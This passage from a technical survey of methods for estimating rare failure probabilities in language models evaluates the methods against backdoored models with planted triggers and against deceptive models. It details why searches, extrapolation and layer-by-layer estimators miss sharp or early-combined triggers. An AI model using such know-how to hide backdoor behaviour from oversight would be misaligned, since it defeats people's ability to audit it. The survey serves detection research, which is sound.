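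### A distribution wide enough to contain the trigger

In both examples, the experimenter knew the trigger and could make sure that D contained it. Someone examining a model that may have learned to deceive does not have that advantage. Wu and Hilton's "wide enough" distribution would avoid this problem by giving at least a tiny probability to every input the model could encounter in deployment.

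The Alignment Research Center suggests some rough ways to build an input distribution D. Adding noise to the training inputs widens the distribution, and in the limit produces the uniform distribution over all possible inputs. D could also be the process a red team uses to generate inputs, and the team might use AI systems to alter training inputs or write new ones.

Very wide distributions are easy to define but rarely produce realistic inputs. Under the uniform rule, a particular 30-token request has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴¹. If a model's trigger is a situation that only a few long, coherent prompts could convey, p may be nearly as small. The Alignment Research Center notes that the failures found under such a distribution may be unlike those that would occur in practice.

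Adding less noise is a compromise. Suppose D takes a real prompt of 30 tokens and replaces each token, with 10% probability, with one drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Most of the prompt stays readable. The two-token trigger requires two consecutive replacements, so its probability is about 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times lower than under the uniform rule. The five-token trigger's probability falls to about 10⁻²⁷. This noise can insert a short string into a real prompt, but it has almost no chance of producing a convincing newspaper from 2032.

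The main objection to the proposal is that the input distribution is hard to choose. It is hard to describe a complicated distribution in which every sample looks realistic. It is even harder to predict that the model might misbehave somewhere in that distribution without being able to name an input that would make it do so. Someone who doesn't know the trigger has to guess what kind of thing it is, such as a date, a topic, or a sign of weak oversight. If the guess is wrong, the trigger may be so unlikely under the chosen distribution that even a perfect estimate of p looks harmless.

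The Alignment Research Center accepts part of this. A red team cannot tell whether a deceptive system would act on an opportunity it expects if the team neither knows about that opportunity nor can recreate it. An extreme case would be a cryptographic puzzle that the system expects someone to solve later. The Center hopes eventually to understand the input distribution as well as the AI system does, so that the estimate includes whatever the system knows about its future inputs. It does not yet have a method for doing this.

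Planted-trigger tests can easily hide the risk that the input distribution D never produces the trigger. An experimenter who picks the trigger first and then writes D to produce it at a convenient rate has already done the hardest part of the estimator's search. A fairer test would have one person fix D and another choose the trigger without seeing D. In some trials D would then never produce the trigger, and the correct estimate would be zero. The experimenter could report how often this happened separately from the accuracy of the estimates when D did contain the trigger.

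### Scoring an estimate

Let q be the estimate and p the true value. The usual measure of error, (p − q)², is nearly useless here. For the two-token trigger, an estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. An estimator that returns 10p has an error 81 times larger, even though it correctly indicates that the model fails on rare inputs.

Wu and Hilton instead adapted the Itakura–Saito loss, which comes from telephony research in the 1960s:

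$$D_{IS}(p,q) = \frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q, so an estimate ten times too high gets the same loss whether p is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻²⁰. The loss is larger for underestimates. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

They also report squared error in log space:

$$(\ln p - \ln q)^2$$

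Squared error in log space treats overestimates and underestimates equally, but it is not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper rule, an estimator minimizes its expected loss by reporting the average of p over the possibilities. Suppose the evidence leaves a 50% chance that a model has a planted trigger, in which case p is 10⁻⁸, and a 50% chance that it is clean, in which case p is 10⁻²⁰. The overall probability of failure is 5 × 10⁻⁹, and reporting that value minimizes the expected Itakura–Saito loss. The expected squared error in log space is lowest at 10⁻¹⁴, which is wrong by a factor of a million in either case.

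Both of these losses are infinite when q is zero, and estimators that search for failing inputs often return exactly zero because they find none. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton passed every estimate x through the formula axᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimise the loss against the true probabilities. To limit overfitting, they scored each target token (the output whose probability they were estimating) with a formula fitted to the other tokens.

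Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that this fit uses the true answers to change the estimates. Those answers would be unknown in a real application. The fit can also make a method look better than it is. If a method always returns zero, the fit changes its estimates to b, the best single guess for the whole set of targets. Wu and Hilton used such a constant as their baseline for random sampling. Its average loss was about 2.5 to 2.6, whereas the unadjusted zeros would have had infinite loss. If every model in a planted-trigger test had a two-token trigger with the same probability, the fitted constant would equal that probability, and even an uninformative estimator would get a perfect score. Scoring each model with a formula fitted to the others would not help, since the others all have the same answer.

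Parulekar and Liu's alternative is the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which stays finite at zero without any fitting. For a single estimate it is

$$B_\varepsilon(p,q) = \int_p^q (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

and for n estimates they take the weighted average

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,\alpha-2-\gamma}\,B_\varepsilon(p_i,q_i)$$

The integral adds up a penalty from the true value to the estimate. The penalty is highest near zero, and α controls how steeply it rises there. At α = 1.5, the loss is about the same for an estimate that is too low by some factor as for one that is too high by that factor. Larger values of α penalize underestimates more. With ε = 0, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 0 gives half the squared error. The weight on each term cancels the effect of p's size, so very rare events count as much as less rare ones. Raising γ above zero makes the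 rarest events count more.

The next table scores several possible estimates for the two-token trigger, where p is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. The last column uses α = 1.5, γ = 0 and ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the settings that Parulekar and Liu used for their roughly symmetric comparison.

| Estimate | Squared error | Itakura–Saito | Log-space squared error | Shifted-Power Bregman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Infinite | Infinite | 115 |
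| 1,000 times too low | 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 992 | 48 | 52 |
| 10 times too low | 1.26 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.7 | 5.3 | 3 |
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times too high | 1.26 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.4 | 5.3 | 3 |
| 1,000 times too high | 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.9 | 48 | 59 |

The penalty for an estimate of zero depends on ε, which the experimenter chooses. Parulekar and Liu suggest a hundredth of the smallest true probability in the test, divided by the largest error factor of interest. That works for their probabilities, which run from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, but planted triggers can cover a much wider range. If a test includes a five-token trigger with probability 10⁻²² and the largest error factor of interest is 1,000, the suggested ε is 10⁻²⁷. The penalty for returning zero would then be about 630 for the five-token trigger but about seven billion for the two-token trigger, enough for one such miss to dominate the average. It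 would be better to score triggers of similar rarity together, each group with its own ε, and to report the number of zeros separately.

The experimenter also has to decide which kind of error is worse. Parulekar and Liu recommend α = 1.5 for comparing methods without favouring either kind, and between 3 and 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where missing a failure is worse than many false alarms. Two of the methods they tested swapped ranks when α rose from 1.5 to 2, so the experimenter should fix α before seeing the estimates.

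Planted triggers can remove sampling noise from the reference probability that estimators are scored against. In Wu and Hilton's test, a reference probability of 10⁻⁹ is estimated from only about four observed cases, and Parulekar and Liu calculate that this makes it uncertain by about 48%. When the experimenter can calculate the trigger's frequency exactly, that noise disappears, and the remaining uncertainty comes from how the model behaves with and without the trigger.

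### Comparing the planted-trigger model with its clean twin

An estimator could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still be useful if it reliably gives a higher estimate for the model with a trigger than for the one without. The Alignment Research Center expects this gap with deceptive models, because even one that is very good at recognising tests will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity.

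A paired test checks for this directly. The experimenter gives the estimator the planted-trigger model and its clean twin, in random order and with the same D and C, and compares the two estimates. If its estimates tend to be too high or too low on every model of that type, the bias largely cancels out in the comparison.

The twin's failure rate determines how large the difference should be. If both models fail at the same rate b without the trigger, then for the two-token trigger, the planted-trigger model's true failure probability is about 1 + 1.2 × 10⁻⁸/b times the twin's. If b is 10⁻¹², the planted-trigger model is about 12,000 times as likely to fail. If b is 10⁻⁶, it is only about 1% more likely to fail, and no realistic estimator would detect that difference.

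A difference between one pair of models is weak evidence, because two clean models trained from different random starting points may also get different estimates. The experimenter needs several clean twins to measure how much the estimates normally vary. With one planted-trigger model and 19 clean twins, an estimator that cannot detect the trigger would still give the planted-trigger model the highest estimate one time in twenty.

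The twins also need the same fine-tuning apart from the trigger. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* compares its trained coding model with the unmodified base model, and many public sleeper agents come with no better control. Fine-tuning changes a network in many ways, so an estimator could give the two models different estimates for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

Changing D gives a further check on this. In the date example, the experimenter can run the paired test once with the year drawn uniformly from twenty years and once with the year fixed at 2023. The planted-trigger model has a true p of 0.05 in the first case and should fail no more often than its twin in the second. If its estimate is still higher than the twin's in the second case, the estimator is reacting to some other trace of the fine-tuning.

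## Estimators that search for inputs or extrapolate from sampled activations

When a failure is too rare to appear in random samples, an estimator can search for inputs that cause it, or extrapolate from the activations on ordinary inputs to cases outside the sample. Wu and Hilton built two estimators of each kind. Parulekar and Liu added a fifth, which extrapolates, in July 2026.

All five estimators solve the same narrow problem, in which a failure means that the model outputs one particular target token, t. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the models in these experiments always output the token with the highest logit. The logit of t on input x is M_t(x).

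### Searching for failing inputs

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution Q that makes the failure more common, then gives each failure less weight to compensate:

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

Here D(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the two distributions give to x. Suppose a model fails if and only if its prompt gives the year as 2024, and D produces that year with probability 10⁻⁹. A tester who suspects a date could instead draw the year evenly from twenty candidates that include 2024. About one run in twenty would then fail, and each failure would count as 10⁻⁹/0.05, or 2 × 10⁻⁸. The expected average over all runs is 10⁻⁹, the correct failure probability, and a few hundred runs are enough to get close to it. Choosing Q is hard when the tester doesn't know what to suspect.

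Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) chooses Q automatically. It treats each position in the input as independent and makes a token more likely there if the token tends to raise the target's logit:

$$Q_i(x_i) \propto D_i(x_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right)$$

The score s_i(x_i) is the average gradient of M_t with respect to having token x_i at position i. The gradient predicts how much the logit would change if the token were swapped in. One backward pass gives this prediction for every token at every position. The temperature T controls how strongly the scores affect Q.

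The scores depend on Q and Q depends on the scores, so ITGIS refines them together:

1. Set all the scores to zero, which makes Q the same as D.
2. Draw 256 inputs from Q and average their gradients.
3. Update the scores with a running average that favours recent batches, and rebuild Q.
4. Repeat for 256 batches, then return the average of the estimates from all of them.

ITGIS cannot represent a rule such as "the last two tokens must match", because it chooses each token separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead:

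$$Q(x) \propto D(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right)$$

There are too many inputs to compute this distribution by listing them all, so MHIS samples from it with a random walk. At each step it picks a random position in the input, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in the right proportions. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreak prompts. They ran 32 walks at once, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and recorded the next 2,048.

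MHIS also has to estimate the constant that makes Q sum to one, and it does this from the same recorded inputs. Substituting that constant into the importance-sampling formula gives

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_{j:\,M(x_j)=t} e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}}$$

The estimate is therefore the weighted share of the walk spent in the failing region. It is accurate only if the walk enters and leaves that region often enough.

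### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

The two search methods, ITGIS and MHIS, return zero if they never find a failing input. The Alignment Research Center says it is more interested in extrapolation for this reason, although it expects that more advanced search methods might have beaten these two.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simplest extrapolation method. It runs the model on ordinary inputs and records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit. It then treats this difference as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and estimates

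$$\hat{p} = \Pr[\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2) \ge 0]$$

In the experiments, Wu and Hilton replaced this expression with a similar one containing four adjustable constants, which they fitted to the true probabilities.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the full vector of activations just before the unembedding, the matrix that converts activations into logits. It first rescales the vectors so that every direction has the same variance and no two perpendicular directions are correlated. This is called whitening. QLD then finds the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output t, and splits each sampled activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b. It pairs every a with every b, including parts from different inputs, and counts how many combinations would produce the target:

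$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\bigl|\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \in S\}\bigr|$$

S is the set of activations for which t has the highest logit. With 65,536 samples, there are about 4.3 billion combinations of a and b. QLD can count the combinations that fall in S without checking each one, because for any given b, the values of a that put the activation in S form a single interval.

The extra combinations only help if both parts contribute to the failure. If a alone decides the outcome, QLD needs about 1/p samples, the same as random sampling. If a and b contribute equally, it needs about 1/√p. QLD also assumes that a and b are independent, while whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Wu and Hilton tried QLD with many more samples and found that its accuracy levelled off below that of the search methods, which they attribute to the independence assumption.

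Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), Parulekar and Liu's method, breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of likelier ones. It scores each activation by the margin s between the target's logit and the highest other logit, so the model outputs t once s reaches zero. For a rising series of levels L₀ < L₁ < … < L_K, with L₀ = −∞ and L_K = 0,

$$\Pr[s \ge 0] = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr[s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}]$$

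The procedure is:

1. Collect activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs, whiten them, and assume that each coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution, which allows more extreme values than a bell curve.
2. Start with 2,000 of the sampled activations and set the first level at the 60th percentile of their scores.
3. Discard the activations below the level and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
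4. Move each copy through 900 small random steps that follow the assumed distribution, rejecting any step that falls below the level.
5. Set a higher level and repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply the surviving fractions together.

About 40% of samples survive each round, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds. The activations that GA-AMLS reaches are points in a continuous space, and Parulekar and Liu warn that some may not correspond to any real input.

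### The rare-token benchmark

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code tokens, English words, Spanish tokens and a simple in-context learning prompt. For nearly every combination of model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each method about 65,536 model calls.

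Both search methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD on average, and QLD beat GLD. GLD was barely better than the constant used as the baseline for random sampling. ITGIS did best on the one-layer model and MHIS did best on the two larger models. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models depend more on interactions between tokens, which ITGIS ignores.

The results differ greatly between distributions, which the averages don't show. On the in-context learning prompts with the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55, compared with 2.30 for ITGIS. On Spanish tokens with the two-layer model, ITGIS had a loss of 1.10, compared with 2.31 for MHIS. QLD beat MHIS on Spanish tokens at all three model sizes.

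Parulekar and Liu reran the benchmark without using the true answers to adjust the estimates. They also fixed a bug that had made QLD less accurate. Both search methods came last on their Shifted-Power Bregman loss. The table gives average losses for the one-, two- and four-layer models, in that order. Lower is better, and losses can only be compared within a column.

| Method | Itakura–Saito, after fitting to the true answers | Shifted-Power, α = 1.5, no fitting | Shifted-Power, α = 2, no fitting |
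|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 / 2.59 / 2.62 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GLD | 2.36 / 2.50 / 2.48 | Not tested | Not tested |
| QLD | 1.70 / 2.09 / 2.16 | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 / 1.70 / 1.92 | 225 / 443 / 707 | 84,000 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| MHIS | 1.55 / 1.65 / 1.48 | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| GA-AMLS | Not tested | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

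The search methods did badly because they often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and no fit replaced those zeros with better estimates.

GA-AMLS did best at α = 1.5, the roughly symmetric setting, although it only narrowly beat QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did best at α = 2, where underestimates are penalized more than overestimates, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the noisiest reference probabilities, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5.

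GA-AMLS performed worst on hexadecimal strings. Without them, its average loss on the two-layer model at α = 1.5 would be about 19 instead of 51. Much of the error came from the distribution assumed for the activations. In a small test on 12 hexadecimal targets, 8% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low with the usual Student-t distribution, compared with 92% with a normal distribution and none with a version of the Student-t that lets several coordinates be extreme together. Estimates for any rare failure depend heavily on the shape assumed for the far tail, because ordinary samples provide little information about it.

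Running GA-AMLS again does not fix these errors, because repeated estimates for the same token usually differed by less than 30%, while the typical error varied between tokens by factors of roughly five to over a thousand. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token.

### Searching for a planted trigger

A limited search found no published run of any of these five methods on a planted-trigger model. The benchmark above measures how often ordinary models output rare tokens. The discussion below of how the methods would behave on planted triggers is therefore based on reasoning rather than reported results.

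Consider again the two-token trigger under uniformly random tokens, with p ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, and let t be the planted output. Suppose that part of the network detects the pair and raises the target's logit by an amount proportional to

$$\max(0,\; a + b - c)$$

where a is 1 if the first trigger token is present, b is 1 if the second follows it in the right place, and either is 0 otherwise. If c is 1.5, one token on its own does nothing. The gradient is zero until both are present, so it gives a search no direction to follow. If c is 0.5, one token already raises the logit, and the gradient then points to the missing one.

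ITGIS would probably miss the trigger in both cases. Only about one random input in 800 contains either token, so few batches include a useful gradient, and it is averaged with many uninformative ones. Even if one token created a gradient of 20 logits towards the other, a single such input in a batch of 256 would raise the missing token's score by at most 0.08. At a temperature of 1, that makes the token only about 8% more likely. ITGIS would do much better if the network responded a little to each trigger token separately, because every input would then provide a useful gradient.

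MHIS has a better chance of finding the trigger pair when c is 0.5. Without help from the gradient, about four of its 98,304 proposals would introduce one of the trigger tokens. Once a walk had one, the higher logit would make it more likely to keep that token, and the gradient would make it more likely to propose the other. When c is 1.5, having one token would have neither effect, and the walk would almost certainly miss the pair.

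If the search fails and nothing else produces t, both methods return zero. If some ordinary inputs also produce t, both methods estimate how common those inputs are, and that estimate would be about the same for the clean twin. In either case, the planted behaviour does not affect the result.

An estimator can find the trigger and still be inaccurate. The pair can start in any of 29 positions, and ITGIS will return about p/29 if it converges on only one. MHIS can overestimate. If one of its 32 walks reaches the pair early and stays there, and the target's logit is 10 higher there than elsewhere, the formula above gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ at a temperature of 1, which is more than a hundred times too high. If every walk got stuck on the trigger, the estimate would be exactly 1. Even with these errors, the estimates would differ clearly from those for a clean twin that almost never outputs t.

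Existing planted-trigger models suggest that part of a trigger can sometimes raise the chance of failure. Microsoft's smallest sleeper agent defected about half the time on a single token of its tag. Under the same random-token distribution, that would produce about 20 failures in 65,536 runs, enough for ordinary sampling to find. The Llama models that needed three or more of the tokens would be a better test of search, because partial matches might guide it but random sampling would rarely find a failure.

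Adversarial training sometimes sharpens a trigger, which removes these partial matches. Experimenters therefore face a trade-off, because the triggers with the most certain true probabilities also give a search the least guidance.

A search can also miss the planted trigger and find only other inputs that cause the failure, as mostly happened in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. An importance sampler that found such inputs would correctly count them towards p, but it might miss the trigger's contribution.

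Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested a local search that makes small changes to a model's outputs, guided by a score. The search found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. The experiment varied the output for a fixed prompt, so it is only indirect evidence about searching for triggers.

### Extrapolating to a planted trigger

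GLD, QLD and GA-AMLS use the model's behaviour on sampled inputs and the final step that turns activations into logits. They don't examine the earlier layers, where a model would normally recognise its trigger. If a planted-trigger model and its clean twin had the same final step and the same activations on every sampled input, the three methods would return the same estimates for both, apart from random variation. This would happen even if the planted-trigger model defected whenever it saw its trigger and the clean twin never did.

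*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) distinguishes inductive estimates, which generalise from observed cases, from deductive ones, which follow from a network's structure. Wu developed the extrapolation methods as simplified versions of deductive methods. But they start from observed activations, so a trigger that affects none of the samples can't affect the estimate.

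Their estimates would depend on how close ordinary activations come to producing the target. GLD would extend its bell curve without accounting for the trigger. QLD would return zero if no combination reached the target. With n = 65,536 samples, its smallest possible positive estimate is 1/n², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too large to match the five-token trigger's probability of about 10⁻²². GA-AMLS could return a much smaller estimate, but because its assumed distribution gives every activation some probability, it could also return a positive estimate for a clean model that no input can make fail.

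An estimate near 10⁻⁸ might look correct for the two-token trigger but be unrelated to it. This is a particular risk with QLD because it tends to overestimate. Running the method on the clean twin would reveal the coincidence.

QLD could extrapolate to the trigger from samples that partly match it. About 81 of the 65,536 samples would contain one of the two trigger tokens. Suppose the final activations recorded each token separately, with one affecting only a and the other only b, and the two effects together were enough to produce t. QLD would then combine the first token's effect in one sample with the second token's effect in another, reproducing the trigger's effect without having sampled the trigger. Each token appears in about one input in 1,600, so the estimate would be about 3.9 × 10⁻⁷. QLD would therefore detect the danger, but its estimate would be 31 times too high because it would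 not account for the requirement that the tokens be adjacent and in order.

That depends on the last layer still containing information about the separate tokens. A network with a sharp trigger may combine them early and pass on only whether the whole trigger is present. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes an example in Gaperon-8B, whose pretraining included a nine-token Latin trigger for switching from English to French. The model combines the trigger tokens in the first 10% to 20% of its layers. In the middle layers, the resulting signal is perpendicular to the direction that normally represents the language, and simple probes still classify the text as English well into the later layers.

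An estimator that looked for French along the usual direction in those layers would therefore miss the signal. The result doesn't show whether ordinary inputs ever activate the trigger's own direction. If they don't, samples provide no information about how far the trigger would push the activations along it. Whitening makes this worse for QLD because it greatly increases distances along directions that barely vary in the samples, so the shortest route to the target will tend to avoid them.

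Extrapolation has a practical advantage for more realistic triggers. ITGIS requires every token to be independent, and importance sampling requires each input's probability under D. GLD and QLD require only samples from D, so they could run on prompts written by another language model, including prompts about dates, news or particular topics. Some of those prompts would still have to activate the trigger's direction.

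### Methods that hold the prompt fixed

Two papers from autumn 2026 keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often randomness in the model's output would produce a rare harmful response.

Yang and colleagues change the weights of a copy of the model so that it fails more often, sample from the copy, and reweight the results to match the original. They tested more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. In one group of tests, on events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the unmodified model. They generate many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished responses by features such as their internal representations.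 They then copy responses in sparse groups and drop some in crowded ones, adjusting the responses' statistical weights to keep the estimate unbiased.

Neither method would reveal a trigger missing from the prompt, but either could help an experimenter check the answer key by measuring how often the model fails on a given prompt without the trigger. This would be most useful when many different responses count as failures, because the experimenter then can't calculate the rate from the probability of one fixed phrase.

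In principle, these methods could also search for triggers if a language model wrote the prompt, because the prompt and response would then form one long random output. But Yang and colleagues' method could easily raise the failure rate of its modified copy of the model by making the copy defect without the trigger, instead of making it write the trigger more often. Reweighting would give those failures almost no weight, because the original model almost never defects without the trigger, so the estimate would still miss the planted behaviour.

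## Estimators that work from the weights without running inputs

A mechanistic estimator calculates the probability of a failure from the weights and the input distribution D, without running the model on any input. It calculates the distribution of the first layer's activations, then the second layer's, and so on to the output. It therefore uses every layer of the network, including the early ones that the extrapolation methods ignore.

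Estimating from the weights could in principle reveal a trigger that no sample contains, because the calculation includes the weights that detect the trigger. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on a model with a planted trigger. Most of the measurements come from networks with random weights, which have no planted trigger, so the arguments for or against using it on triggers rely largely on worked examples.

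### Carrying a bell curve through the layers

The simplest version treats the activations in each layer as a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. Two things define it: the mean of each activation (the vector μ) and the covariance of each pair (the matrix Σ). A typical layer first multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and this step is easy to follow exactly:

$$\mu' = W\mu, \qquad \Sigma' = W\Sigma W^{\top}$$

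The layer then applies an activation function to each number separately, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is no longer Gaussian, but the method calculates its mean and covariance and approximates it with a Gaussian that has the same ones. For example, if the input to a ReLU is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, and half of its values are exactly zero. The approximating Gaussian puts about a quarter of its values below zero, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

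The Alignment Research Center explains that matching a distribution's mean and covariance gives the closest Gaussian by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the catastrophe detector C is also a neural network, the same calculation continues through C, and the estimate of p is the resulting probability that C returns 1.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) trace versions of this idea back to a 1999 paper by Frey and Hinton. They also cite a 2022 paper by Fischer and colleagues, who used it to train small image classifiers. This kind of calculation can therefore work on some trained networks, at least for average behaviour.

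### A trigger made of four features

A bell curve can give a badly wrong estimate of the probability of a rare failure. Suppose the network adds four features of the input, and a unit fires if the sum is above 3.5. Each feature is 0 or 1, and each is 1 on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. The unit fires only if all four features are 1, so the true probability is 0.01⁴, or 10⁻⁸.

The sum has a mean of 0.04 and a variance of 4 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0396. The cutoff of 3.5 is therefore 17.4 standard deviations above the mean, and a Gaussian with this mean and variance gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁸. This estimate is too low by a factor of more than 10⁵⁹, even though the mean and variance are exact.

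The error grows as features become rarer. Each token in the two-token trigger has a 1/48,262 chance of appearing in a given position. The probability of finding both in two given positions is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, but a Gaussian fitted to the sum of the two features, with a threshold of 1.5, gives about 10⁻¹¹⁸⁰⁰.

Multiplying the four features' probabilities immediately gives the probability that the unit fires if the features are independent, as in ARC's toy example with 20 features. But if the four features always occur together, the unit fires on 1% of inputs, and the product is a million times too low.

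### Adding higher cumulants

Cumulants measure how far a set of quantities departs from independence. The partition formula defines them:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1\cdots X_k] = \sum_{\pi}\;\prod_{S\in\pi}\kappa[X_s : s\in S]$$

The sum runs over every way π of dividing the k quantities into groups, and κ is the cumulant of a group. For two quantities the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2] = \kappa[X_1]\,\kappa[X_2] + \kappa[X_1,X_2]$$

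A first-order cumulant is a mean. A second-order cumulant is a covariance, which is the part of the average product of two variables that their means don't account for. A third-order cumulant is the part of the average product of three variables that their means and covariances don't account for, and so on. For a Gaussian, all cumulants above the second order are zero.

The product of the four features is 1 exactly when all four are on, so the formula gives the probability of that event directly. The next table shows how the estimate changes as an estimator includes more cumulants, with the Gaussian fitted to the sum for comparison.

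| Estimate | Features independent | Features always together |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to the sum | 5 × 10⁻⁶⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Product of the means | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Means and covariances | 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Up to third-order cumulants | 10⁻⁸ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Up to fourth-order cumulants | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 |
| Truth | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 |

Using covariances alone gives an estimate within a factor of 34 here, because features that always occur together are also strongly correlated in pairs. A trained network could contain a less obvious relationship. Suppose any three of the features are independent, but the fourth is always on when the other three are. The true probability that all four are on is then 10⁻⁶. Every cumulant that links two or three different features is zero, so an estimator that stops at the third order would return 10⁻⁸.

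The estimate also depends on how the estimator represents the unit. If the estimator keeps the sum and only corrects the bell curve for the sum's third and fourth cumulants, using the standard series, the estimate for independent features rises from 5 × 10⁻⁶⁸ to about 5 × 10⁻⁶³. The estimator can use the product only after someone has identified the four features and recognized that the unit combines them.

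A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds features by learning to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. If researchers train it on ordinary samples, it will probably have no entry for a trigger that never appears in them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a variant that fits each layer's features to a distribution calculated from the layer before, so that rare inputs count even if nobody has sampled one. However, the objective still rewards features for describing typical activations. A "lethality" feature that matters only just before a catastrophe would contribute almost nothing to it, and ARC had not worked out a better objective.

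### When two layers compute the same thing

Even with good features, a calculation that goes through the network layer by layer can lose information about how a value was computed. The Alignment Research Center gives an example with a pseudorandom function h, which returns 1 on half of all inputs but looks random to anyone who doesn't compute it. The first layer takes an input x and passes on both x and h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the true probability of a 1 is 1.

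A layer-by-layer estimator that can't follow h would treat the first result as a coin flip unrelated to x. At the second layer, it would treat h(x) as another coin flip and estimate the chance of a match as 0.5. With thirty such bits instead of one, the estimate would fall to 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹, even though the match happens every time.

A planted trigger could cause the same error. If two layers each checked for the same trigger, which was too complicated for the estimator to analyze, and the model defected only when both checks succeeded, a layer-by-layer estimate would be p² instead of p, where p is the probability of the trigger. For a trigger as rare as the two-token one, the estimate would be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸.

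In ARC's example, the solution is to recognise that both layers compute h and treat it as a single coin flip. This requires modelling the activations of all the layers together, which creates another problem. Suppose half of a group of models fail on a single input out of N possible ones, the other half never fail, and telling them apart takes too much computation. A sensible estimate for any one model is 1/(2N). But if the estimator only allows combinations of activations that some real input produces, its answer is the model's exact failure rate on some distribution of inputs. That rate can be positive only if the model has a failing input. Since checking for one takes too much computation, the estimator would generally have to return zero.

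Allowing impossible combinations of activations is also risky, because a network might check its own activations for consistency. The estimator would then predict that the check sometimes fails, even though it always passes. ARC tentatively proposes calculating summary statistics, such as cumulants, without requiring that any actual distribution has them.

### Results on random networks

In May 2026, Wu and colleagues reported the most extensive test of cumulant propagation, which carries cumulants through the layers up to some maximum order K. They used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. The inputs were Gaussian. The procedure is:

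1. Start with the input's cumulants. Each input has variance 1 and every other cumulant is zero.
2. At each weight matrix, transform the cumulants exactly, multiplying by the weights once for each quantity in the group.
3. At each activation function, calculate the new cumulants approximately and drop those above order K.
4. At the output, return the mean. If the last step is a threshold that gives 1 or 0, this mean is a probability.

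The third step needs a simpler stand-in for the activation function. Hermite polynomials are a family that begins 1, z, z² − 1, and no two of them are correlated when z follows a standard Gaussian. The Hermite expansion of a function φ is

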